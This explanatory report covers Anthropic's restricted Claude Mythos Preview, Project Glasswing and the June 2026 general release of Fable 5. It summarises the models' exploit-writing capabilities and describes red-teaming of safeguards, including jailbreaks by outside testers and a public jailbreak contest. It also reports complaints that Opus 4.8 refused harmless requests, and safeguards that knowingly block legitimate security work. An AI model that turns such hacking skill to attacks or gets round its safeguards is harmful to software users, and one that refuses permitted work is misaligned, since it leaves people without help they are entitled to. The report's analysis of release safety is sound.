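# Anthropic's May 2026 plan to release Mythos-class models to all customers

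## What is Mythos, and why was it withheld from the public?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said on 28 May 2026 that it expected to bring "Mythos-class models" to all its customers "in the coming weeks". Seven weeks earlier it had limited the first such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The wider release came on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as a safer model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions.

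"Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for a level of capability above Opus, previously its top tier. The class includes Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All large programs contain mistakes. Most do little harm, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider steal data or take over the machine. A vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about is called a zero-day, and no fix for it exists yet. A fix is called a patch, and it protects a computer only after someone installs it there.

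An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and developing one can be much harder than finding the vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes several thousand scans that Mythos Preview made of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack because the kernel has several layers of defence.

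Work on vulnerabilities is dual use, meaning that it can serve harmless or harmful ends. A bank's security team and a criminal gang might type the same request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests and risks, sorts such requests by how often they are innocent. Requests to build a computer worm almost never are, requests to find vulnerabilities usually are, and requests to write exploits fall somewhere between, since an attempted exploit can be the best way to learn how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that would have looked harmless from the code because the standard defences seemed to protect against it. Only the model's working exploit revealed that none of those defences applied.

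General release means making a model available to any customer without vetting. The developer cannot tell in advance whether a customer is a bank or a criminal gang, so it has to rely on safeguards around the model.

### How a general-purpose model became good at hacking

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, like the Claude models people use for writing and programming. Anthropic did not explicitly train it to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill at this to broader improvements in coding, reasoning and working for long stretches without help.

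To test the model, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability, and let it work without further input. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to check the guess. It repeated this until it either had a bug report with a demonstration or found nothing to report. A good programmer debugs unfamiliar code in much the same way. To cover a large project, the researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and began with the files most likely to contain flaws.

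Mythos's cybersecurity skill comes from its general ability, so it is hard to separate from the rest of the model. The same improvements that help it patch a flaw also help it exploit one. Other developers can also expect to produce models with this skill without aiming for it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that every other leading lab is pursuing the same general improvements.

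Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out the sandbox that normally isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and Anthropic reports that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. These caveats don't explain the gap between the models, though, because Opus 4.6 had the same advantages.

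Mythos Preview also reduced the skill needed to develop an exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by morning.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, gives three examples of the thousands of zero-days it says Mythos Preview found. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the third example, Mythos Preview chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of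 the machine.

Chaining matters because an attacker can often do little with a single flaw. Linux places its kernel at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting until a second flaw reveals the layout. That makes the Linux example the most worrying of the three. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash machines but not take control of them, and Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical because they thought it would be difficult to exploit. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings.

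Maintainers had patched all three before the announcement, so outsiders could do some checking. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, independent developer Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD fix to 25 March 2026 and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February. The company first held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The public learned of Mythos about a month later, when a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post, according to Platformer.

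Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to it for defensive security work. Most of the outside launch partners were large technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own code and the open-source code that others depend on.

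Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a piece of text about the length of a short word. That is five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic launched on 28 May. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, so that the safeguards would not hinder trusted defenders. In return, it asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and it promised to publish a report within 90 days.

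Accounts of the programme give different numbers of members, mostly because they count different groups. The launch announcement names eleven organisations besides Anthropic. Together with the "over 40" others, that makes a little more than 50, which Anthropic rounded to "approximately 50 partners" in its update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Platformer's figure of more than 40 companies seems to leave out the eleven named partners, while the "handful of large tech and Wall Street companies" in Insurance Journal (2026) fits only those eleven. The programme therefore had about 50 partners when Anthropic announced its plan for a wide release. Five days later, on 2 June, the company invited roughly 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

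### The argument for a head start

If a developer releases a model like this to everyone at once, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, but defenders have much more work to do. An attacker needs the model, a target and an exploit that works. Defenders have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the software, wait for a patch and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic explains that researchers, by long-standing convention, keep a new flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. At the April launch, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found.

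Publishing a patch can make things worse for a while, because anyone can study the change and work out what the flaw was. Security researchers use the term N-day for a flaw that is public but still open on machines whose owners have not updated. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write exploits for those 40 that would raise a user's privileges on the machine, and more than half of its attempts succeeded. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, while a skilled researcher had historically needed days or weeks for each bug.

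That experiment has limitations. The two exploits that the researchers published work only if a certain setting is on, and most well-protected machines have it off. Some of these old bugs may also have been in the model's training data, though the researchers doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws. Even a weaker result would have been a problem for defenders, because the model shortens the time from patch to attack without making organizations such as hospitals install updates sooner.

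Anthropic worried more about exploits than about bug-finding. Opus 4.6, which any customer could use, already found serious flaws almost everywhere the researchers looked. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout. Their greatest concern was that it could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

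Carlini and colleagues expect models of this kind to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare them with fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input to see whether it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is less reassuring about the period before defenders benefit most, when the researchers think attackers could have the advantage if AI companies are careless about releases.

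Anthropic also could not decide alone how long the head start would last. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that models that anyone can download would take "something like six months" to catch up at finding bugs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecasts that many other companies will have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. On either estimate, withholding Mythos Preview could only delay the spread of these skills, so the value of the delay depended on how much software the partners fixed in the meantime.

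The restriction also put organisations outside the programme at a disadvantage. They had to prepare for the same attackers as its members but without access to Mythos, and Carlini and colleagues could only advise them to start practising with the weaker models already on sale. The restriction also concentrated a good deal of power. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed that a private company now held "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known piece of software.

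Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview despite these drawbacks. It notes in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, did not require this. The company made the decision separately, largely because of cybersecurity concerns, and said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

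Willison pointed out that a company gets a lot of attention when it calls its own product too dangerous to sell. He still thought the caution was justified, because maintainers of major open-source projects had independently begun to report a flood of good AI-written bug reports. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, security experts were divided over whether the model was a real break from its predecessors or the next step on an already troubling path.

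The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI withheld in February 2019 over "concerns about malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. It then published larger versions in stages and the full model nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic could show actual flaws its model had found in widely used software, whereas OpenAI had acted on a prediction of harm.

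## What did Anthropic announce on 28 May 2026?

Anthropic announced its plan to release Mythos-class models to all customers near the end of a blog post launching Claude Opus 4.8, an upgrade to the best model any customer could buy. Most of the post covers coding, honesty and new features. The plan takes up four sentences under the heading "What's next?".

### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic called Opus 4.8 "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor", Opus 4.7, which it had released just over a month earlier. Willison found it refreshing that an AI lab would describe a release so honestly. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Willison noted that little else had changed either: the new model could take in the same amount of text at once, and its training data ended in the same month. Some test scores barely moved. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s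 Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* reported a rise from 82.8% to 83.4% on a test of operating a computer.

Anthropic stressed improved honesty most. In its tests, Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Anthropic also cut the price of "fast mode", which runs the model at 2.5 times its normal speed, by two thirds. Claude Code, its programming tool, gained a way to run hundreds of copies of the model on one large job. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, reported that the testing firm Andon Labs found Opus 4.8 worse than Opus 4.7 at some business tasks, and that some users complained that it refused harmless requests.

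In the system card it published the same day, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was still weaker overall than Mythos Preview. The size of the gap in cybersecurity varied by task. In one test, both models, with safeguards switched off, were asked to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a general description. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of them on the first try, and Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1%.

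The gap was much wider when the models had to write exploits. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, again without the browser's sandbox, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of 250 trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. In another test, the models had to find a flaw in fully patched software by themselves before trying to exploit it. Mythos Preview found a path to a working exploit for 12 targets, and Opus 4.8 found none. So the new model did not give the public the skill that had worried Anthropic most in April, although it did improve on Opus 4.7, which had succeeded in only 1.2% of the Firefox trials.

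Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model", meaning roughly the one that behaves most as its developers intend, and said Opus 4.8 only came close. The company had withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what people might do with it, however well the model behaved.

### The four sentences on Mythos

Anthropic said it planned to release "a new class of model with even higher intelligence than Opus". It said a small number of organisations were using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity work, and that models of this level "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released". It said it was making "swift progress" on those safeguards and expected that within weeks it would be able to offer "Mythos-class models" to "all our customers".

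"Mythos-class models" describes how capable the models would be. Anthropic could have kept its word by releasing a successor to Mythos Preview, several models at different prices, or Mythos Preview itself with better safeguards. It did not commit to any of these, and it did not name what it would release. The phrase "new class" is a little confusing, since the class was new only to ordinary customers and Mythos Preview had belonged to it since April.

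The phrase "all our customers" specifies who would get a model, but not what they could do with it. Anthropic could not easily remove the hacking ability from a model of this class, but it could sell the model and block most attempts to use that ability. It already did this on a smaller scale with Opus 4.8. According to the system card, Anthropic blocked exploit development by default, and security professionals could apply for an exemption through the Cyber Verification Program. A bank's security team might therefore get a Mythos-class model with more restrictions than Glasswing partners had.

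Anthropic also did not say which subscriptions would include the new models, though it did specify who could use the smaller features it launched that day. The new tool in Claude Code was for Enterprise, Team and Max subscribers, and a setting for how much effort Claude puts into an answer was for everyone.

On 28 May, Anthropic said it expected "to be able to" release Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". This was a cautious forecast, since strictly speaking it predicted that Anthropic would be in a position to release them. Anthropic gave no date and did not say what it would do if the work took longer. Customers waited twelve days, but anyone planning around the announcement could not have known that, and a delay until July would have fitted the wording nearly as well.

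The forecast also depended on safeguards that were not yet finished. Six days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models. On 28 May it reported "swift progress" but did not say how much work remained. If a release depends on whether safeguards work, the developer can't be sure of the timing until it has tested them, and once it has told customers to expect a product within weeks, it has a reason to hope that the tests go well. Anthropic did at least state clearly, before giving the forecast, that the release depended on the safeguards.

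Anthropic mentioned only cyber safeguards in the May post, but the model that customers received in June also had safeguards on sensitive biology questions.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic gave no price for the new models, though the price would affect how many customers could use them. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing partners five times as much as Opus 4.8 once their credits ran out. At that price, a small business with access to a model could rarely afford to use it.

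Anthropic also did not describe the tests that the safeguards had to pass. "Stronger" presumably meant stronger than those on Opus 4.8, but Anthropic did not say by how much. It could have given a maximum share of harmful requests that might get through, or a number of hours that the safeguards had to withstand expert attackers. It could also have said how many harmless requests it was willing to block by mistake, which matters a lot to defenders because much of their work looks like an attacker's. Without such a standard, outsiders could not tell on 28 May whether the safeguards were nearly ready, and would not be able to tell later whether Anthropic had lowered its requirements to meet its forecast.

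Anthropic also did not say whether anyone outside the company would examine the new safeguards, or whether an outsider's objection could hold up the release. It had used outside testers before. The system card for Opus 4.8 includes work by Andon Labs and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Under the plan described in the post, Anthropic would develop the safeguards and decide when they were good enough.

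The passage does not mention governments. The Friday before, Insurance Journal reported, Anthropic had said it planned to work with the US and allied governments to expand Project Glasswing. It did not say whether those governments would have any part in a general release, which would give far more users access to the same class of model.

Customers also had no hint that there would be two versions, one for everybody and one with fewer safeguards for vetted users. Even on 9 June, when both existed, Axios reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for the programme that would give more vetted users access to the version with fewer safeguards.

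Some of these gaps exist because the announcement was a few lines at the end of a product launch, where companies seldom describe their safety tests. Anthropic normally publishes a system card with each major model, but outsiders then see the evidence only at release, too late to influence the decision.

### Signs of a launch before the announcement

On 23 May, five days before the announcement, the site TestingCatalog, which looks for unreleased features in AI products, posted that the name "Mythos 1" had briefly appeared in Claude. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic prepares Mythos 1 for Claude Code and Claude Security* reported that new text in the source code referred to access to "the Claude Mythos model" in those two products. The model's technical name was "claude-mythos-1-preview". Claude Security finds vulnerabilities in a company's software, and Anthropic then offered it only to enterprise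 customers.

The story spread quickly, and later reports added to it slightly. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model may be coming to Claude Code* reported that Anthropic appeared to be preparing a public rollout. Windows Report's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Appears in Public Claude Tools Ahead of Possible Launch* credited BleepingComputer with the discovery, while Mint's *Why Mythos could be launching sooner than you think* traced it to TestingCatalog.

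The names were good evidence that Anthropic was connecting a Mythos model to its own tools, but much weaker evidence of a public release. Divya (2026), in *Anthropic’s secretive Mythos AI appears inside Claude code, then vanishes*, reported that the references soon disappeared, and that people had suggested an accident, an internal test or access for selected partners. The word "preview" and the link to an enterprise product fit partner access at least as well as a general launch.

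TestingCatalog's record on the details was mixed. It also passed on a rumour that Opus 4.8 might arrive within weeks, and Anthropic launched that model five days after the post about Mythos. But the model released to the public in June was called Claude Fable 5, not "Mythos 1".

### How the news organisations reported it

By 28 May, some readers were expecting "Mythos", and several headlines announced it. The clearest case is from Reuters. *Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos in coming weeks, launches Opus 4.8* (Kachwala, 2026) said the company was working to release its "Mythos model" to all customers in the coming weeks. This described a class of models as a single model, and the headline presented an expected release as a scheduled one. The story described the concern about the model's cybersecurity capabilities but did not mention that the release depended on new safeguards. A shorter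 version used "Mythos models", which is closer to the original, but also left out the condition.

This matters more for Reuters than for most outlets because other publications reprint its stories. Someone who saw only the headline could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would soon sell the model it withheld in April, unchanged, to anyone.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* was more careful. Its headline named the model Anthropic had released, and the article reported that a Mythos-class model should be available to all customers once stronger safeguards are developed. It also noted that Opus 4.8 "still isn't Mythos". Help Net Security's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8, prepares Mythos-class models for all customers* also referred to Mythos-class models and included the condition about safeguards. Gizmodo described a new class of model with capabilities said to be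 on a par with those of Mythos, which is probably the most natural reading of Anthropic's text.

In other coverage, the article was often more accurate than its headline. Fortune's headline said that Anthropic had announced its "Mythos" model was coming soon, while Nolan's story referred to "Mythos-class models" and mentioned the company's promise to develop safeguards first. The Next Web put "Mythos is coming in weeks" in its headline and gave the condition near the end of its section on Mythos. It also wrote that the new class would be based on the "Claude Mythos architecture", a technical detail that is not in Anthropic's post. Quartz (2026) opened by saying that the Mythos model might reach the public within weeks and explained several paragraphs later that the safeguards would have to be finished first.

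The shortcut is understandable. Mythos Preview was the only Mythos-class model that anyone outside Anthropic had heard of, and "Mythos" fits in a headline. Anthropic had also named the class after the model, which made the two easy to confuse. The company announced the same day that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's, so there was a lot of other news to cover.

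Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), by contrast, made the plan the main story and Opus 4.8 the background. It described "new" models, which avoided suggesting that Mythos Preview itself was going on sale. It reported the progress on safeguards in its second paragraph, although it quoted Anthropic as promising "stronger safety safeguards" where the post has "stronger cyber safeguards".

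Bloomberg also went further than Anthropic by saying that the new models would have "cybersecurity capabilities comparable to Mythos". Anthropic had referred to a capability level and higher intelligence, but had not said how much of the hacking ability customers could use. Bloomberg's description may well have been right about the underlying models, but it did not account for safeguards that would keep most customers from using those capabilities.

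Bloomberg then contrasted the plan with the company's earlier warnings, calling Mythos a technology that Anthropic had "previously said was too dangerous" for the general public. In April Anthropic had described a model that could exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Seven weeks later it was preparing to offer models of the same class to anyone with an account, while competing hard with OpenAI and discussing a stock market listing.

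"Too dangerous" was Bloomberg's paraphrase, and it is ambiguous. If Anthropic meant that nobody outside a vetted group should ever use such a model, the new plan contradicted its warning. But Anthropic may have meant that the model was too dangerous to release without better safeguards, in which case the plan could be consistent with the warning, provided the safeguards worked.

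## Did the plan reverse Anthropic's earlier position?

The plan of 28 May did not reverse Anthropic's stated policy. The company had said since 7 April that it wanted to offer Mythos-class models widely once it had safeguards for them. The timing did change. Anthropic called the goal "eventual" in April but reached it nine weeks later. A week before the release, it was still writing that nobody had built the necessary safeguards.

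### The statements in order

In the Glasswing announcement of 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". In the same sentence, it stated an "eventual goal" of letting users deploy Mythos-class models "at scale", for cybersecurity and many other purposes. The company said this would require progress on safeguards, which it would first test on an Opus model that posed less risk.

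Anthropic put the decision more bluntly in the abstract of that day's system card. It wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, and it left out the condition that might change this. Further into the system card, though, Anthropic said it was developing "the next generation of general-access models" and safeguards to go with them. It also sketched rules for general-release models with strong hacking skills, under which it would block requests for things like computer worms and, in many or most cases, requests for exploits.

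On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with the first of the new safeguards. During training it had also experimented with limiting the model's hacking skills relative to its other abilities. It said observing the safeguards in real use would help it work towards its "eventual goal of a broad release of Mythos-class models".

Anthropic's tone had changed by 22 May. It wrote that no company, itself included, had "safeguards strong enough" to prevent misuse of Mythos-class models, and gave this as the reason it had not released one to the public. But it also looked forward to a general release "in the near future", once it had the "far stronger safeguards" it needed. Six days later, it reported "swift progress" and expected to release the models to all customers "in the coming weeks".

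On 2 June, while expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that it had "yet to develop", and that to its knowledge no other developer had developed them either. It said that making them "both strong and precise enough" was a major challenge because cybersecurity skills can help or harm. It said it was working "as quickly as we can" but no longer mentioned weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

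The intended audience seems to grow over these nine weeks. In the April announcement, "at scale" could have meant a much larger Project Glasswing, with thousands of vetted organisations. The phrase became "broad release" later in April, "general release" on 22 May and "all our customers" on 28 May. But the April system card already discussed general-access models with strong hacking skills, which makes it less likely that Anthropic changed its mind about the audience.

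### The model, the class and the timing

Whether Anthropic reversed its position depends on which decision is meant. It kept to its stated plan for Mythos Preview. It did not put that model on general sale in June, and it offered partners who already had access an upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's earlier wording, "do not plan to", was also weaker than "will not", so even a later release of Mythos Preview would not have broken a promise.

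Anthropic's position on the class also stayed the same. From 7 April to 2 June, it said that it wanted a wide release and that the safeguards had to come first. It stressed the release to customers in the 28 May product launch, and the missing safeguards to security teams in the Glasswing post five days later.

The change was in the timing. In April, Anthropic described the release as "eventual" and gave no date. After 51 days it said "in the coming weeks", and after 63 days it released Fable 5.

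### The case for continuity

Anthropic's actions are better evidence than its wording that the plan continued its earlier position, because it took the steps it had announced, in the same order. On 7 April it said it would test safeguards on a less dangerous model and open the Cyber Verification Program. It did both on 16 April. It kept similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, so customers had been using models with cyber safeguards for almost eight weeks when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had said in April that these safeguards were preparation for a wider release of Mythos-class models, though it might have added them to Opus models anyway.

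The June release was also more restrictive than the plan Anthropic outlined in April. Anthropic had planned to allow most requests to find vulnerabilities, and it allowed them by default on Opus 4.8. On Fable 5 it blocked many of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In most products Opus 4.8 handled the blocked requests instead, so Anthropic concluded in the Fable 5 system card that Fable 5 gave people no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did. If that is right, the public got a Mythos-class model for other work, while only vetted users had access to the hacking skill that had worried Anthropic in April. This defence fails if attackers can get around the safeguards.

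At the launch, Anthropic itself argued that the plan was consistent with its earlier position. It recalled that in April it had "hoped to eventually release Mythos-level capabilities to all our users", so long as it had safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse". This summary is fair, but it makes both the goal and the condition sound firmer than they were. In the April announcement, Anthropic wrote "our users", without "all", and called for "progress" on safeguards rather than reliability.

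### The case for reversal

Judging by the test results, the distinction between Mythos Preview and its class seems small. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Anthropic reported in the system card that, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials on the Firefox test, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute found the two models similar on its hacking tests, although only Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, and in June it built a public product on a model at least roughly as capable.

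The speed of the change also supports this reading, since most people would take "eventual" to mean more than two months away. In the April announcement, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's digital infrastructure "might take years", and it gave itself 90 days just to report what it had learned from Project Glasswing. It announced and carried out the wide release before those 90 days were up. Axios described the change as a move from no sufficient safeguards to a public version in less than three months, but also noted that wider access had always depended on safeguards.

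The first of these arguments would succeed if Anthropic's only defence were that it had withheld Mythos Preview and released a model with a different name, Fable 5. But Anthropic had said from the first day that it hoped to release Mythos-class models, and any such model would have had roughly the same capabilities as Mythos Preview. The continuity case rests on the condition about safeguards, and equal capability does not show that Anthropic dropped that condition.

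The speed of the plan shows that Anthropic gave people a poor idea of its schedule. A hospital or software company outside Project Glasswing that relied on the word "eventual" had less time to prepare than it might have expected. But Anthropic had set no date, so it did not break a commitment. It had also warned in April that AI capabilities would advance substantially within months, which should have made readers doubt that the delay would be long.

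The June release fits what Anthropic said in April, but this is weak evidence of continuity. Anthropic had promised to release a model once its safeguards were ready, and it judged them against a standard it had not published, so almost any release date would have fit the promise. It would be a reversal in substance if Anthropic released the model despite having good reason to think the safeguards fell short. The last week before the launch is the best place to look for signs of that.

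### The seven days before the release

Some version of Anthropic's safeguards almost certainly existed on 2 June, although its statements, taken literally, imply that it had no adequate safeguards then and had them on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, "in the weeks leading up to the launch". Those testers would have needed safeguards to test. They included the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

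Both statements can still be true if "develop" meant finishing the safeguards and showing that they worked. Anthropic already had safeguards on 28 May that stopped straightforward requests. It reported that day that Opus 4.8 scored zero on the Firefox test with them on. They were much weaker against someone trying to get around them. An automated attacker that Anthropic built still got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks, most of them simple. So Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had yet to develop strong enough safeguards, even though it already had working ones.

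The system card for Fable 5 contains some evidence that the safeguards changed late. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak) that let it exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the method against an earlier version and needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch version. If those days were consecutive, the firm had the launch version by about 4 June. That would fit with Anthropic finishing the safeguards around the time of the 2 June post and spending the following days confirming that they held. But several people may have shared the five days of work, and the firm may have started well before June, so the date is only a rough estimate.

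Some of the favourable results may also have arrived that week. By 5 June, participants in a public contest had made about 100,000 attempts to defeat very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most harmful requests. Anthropic does not say when the contest began, so most of the attempts may have come after 2 June, or the company may already have had much of this evidence when it wrote that the safeguards did not exist.

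Anthropic may also have stopped insisting on precision. On 2 June it said the safeguards had to be strong and precise, meaning that they should stop attackers without blocking many harmless requests. On 9 June it claimed only that they were strong. It admitted that they were "stricter than would be ideal", and in the system card it said it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". It later described a "safety margin" much larger than in any previous launch, which meant knowingly blocking many probably harmless requests so that customers could use the model's other abilities.

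Giving up precision would help explain how Anthropic went from "yet to develop" to "robust enough" so quickly, because it is much easier to stop nearly all dangerous requests if many innocent ones can be stopped too. The lost precision would mainly harm customers doing legitimate security or biology work, rather than the possible victims of an attack. Anthropic has said openly that it made this trade-off, but not when. If it had already accepted the loss of precision in May, the trade-off cannot explain what changed between 2 and 9 June.

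A change in how strong the safeguards had to be would be more worrying. On 22 May Anthropic wrote about safeguards strong enough to "prevent" misuse that could cause severe harm. At the launch, it said that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. In the system card, it said it expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is a weaker standard than "prevent" suggests, and Anthropic had not mentioned it in its posts of 22 May, 28 May or 2 June. It may still be a sensible goal, since no developer knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak, and Anthropic may have meant this all along.

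Another possibility is that Anthropic reused an old description without checking it against the latest tests. The 2 June passage resembles the one from 22 May, but nothing published confirms this. If this happened, Anthropic gave the public outdated information about its safeguards in a post meant to help defenders prepare.

Dated records could settle most of this if they showed when Anthropic fixed the launch version, what tests of that version found each day, and when the company wrote down the standard the version had to meet. If Anthropic set the standard before June and the safeguards first met it between 2 and 9 June, both statements were accurate. If the safeguards had already met it in May, the 2 June statement was too pessimistic. If the test results barely changed between 2 and 9 June but the standard did, Anthropic probably adjusted the standard to fit the schedule it had announced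 on 28 May.

The system card gives results for the safeguards but dates few of them, and it does not say when Anthropic adopted the "several days" standard. According to the card, the UK AI Security Institute had only a short time to test the launch version. Within a few hours it found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. It was still working on longer attacks when Anthropic released Fable 5.

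## Why did Anthropic want a wide release so soon?

Anthropic gave three reasons for a wide release: other companies would soon have similar models, many more defenders needed access, and the model was useful for a lot of work outside security. The company did not cite its rivalry with OpenAI or its plans to sell shares, though both gave it an incentive to hurry. The third reason fits the product best, because Claude Fable 5 was better at programming and office work but gave defenders little new help finding flaws.

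### The spread of similar models

In April, Anthropic expected another AI company to release a model with similar hacking skills in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 2 June it forecast that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The second forecast was bolder because it covered many companies instead of one, and its latest date was June 2027 instead of October 2027.

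The six months ended on 2 December 2026, and by then OpenAI clearly had such a model. In September it began offering GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI reported that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department. AISI had not planted a route to it. Both models succeeded in every completed run, and the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

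AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The comparison with Mythos Preview is also indirect, because AISI had tested that model in April on a smaller, weakly defended network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results don't prove that the new models could break into a well-guarded company, but they leave little doubt that OpenAI has matched Mythos Preview.

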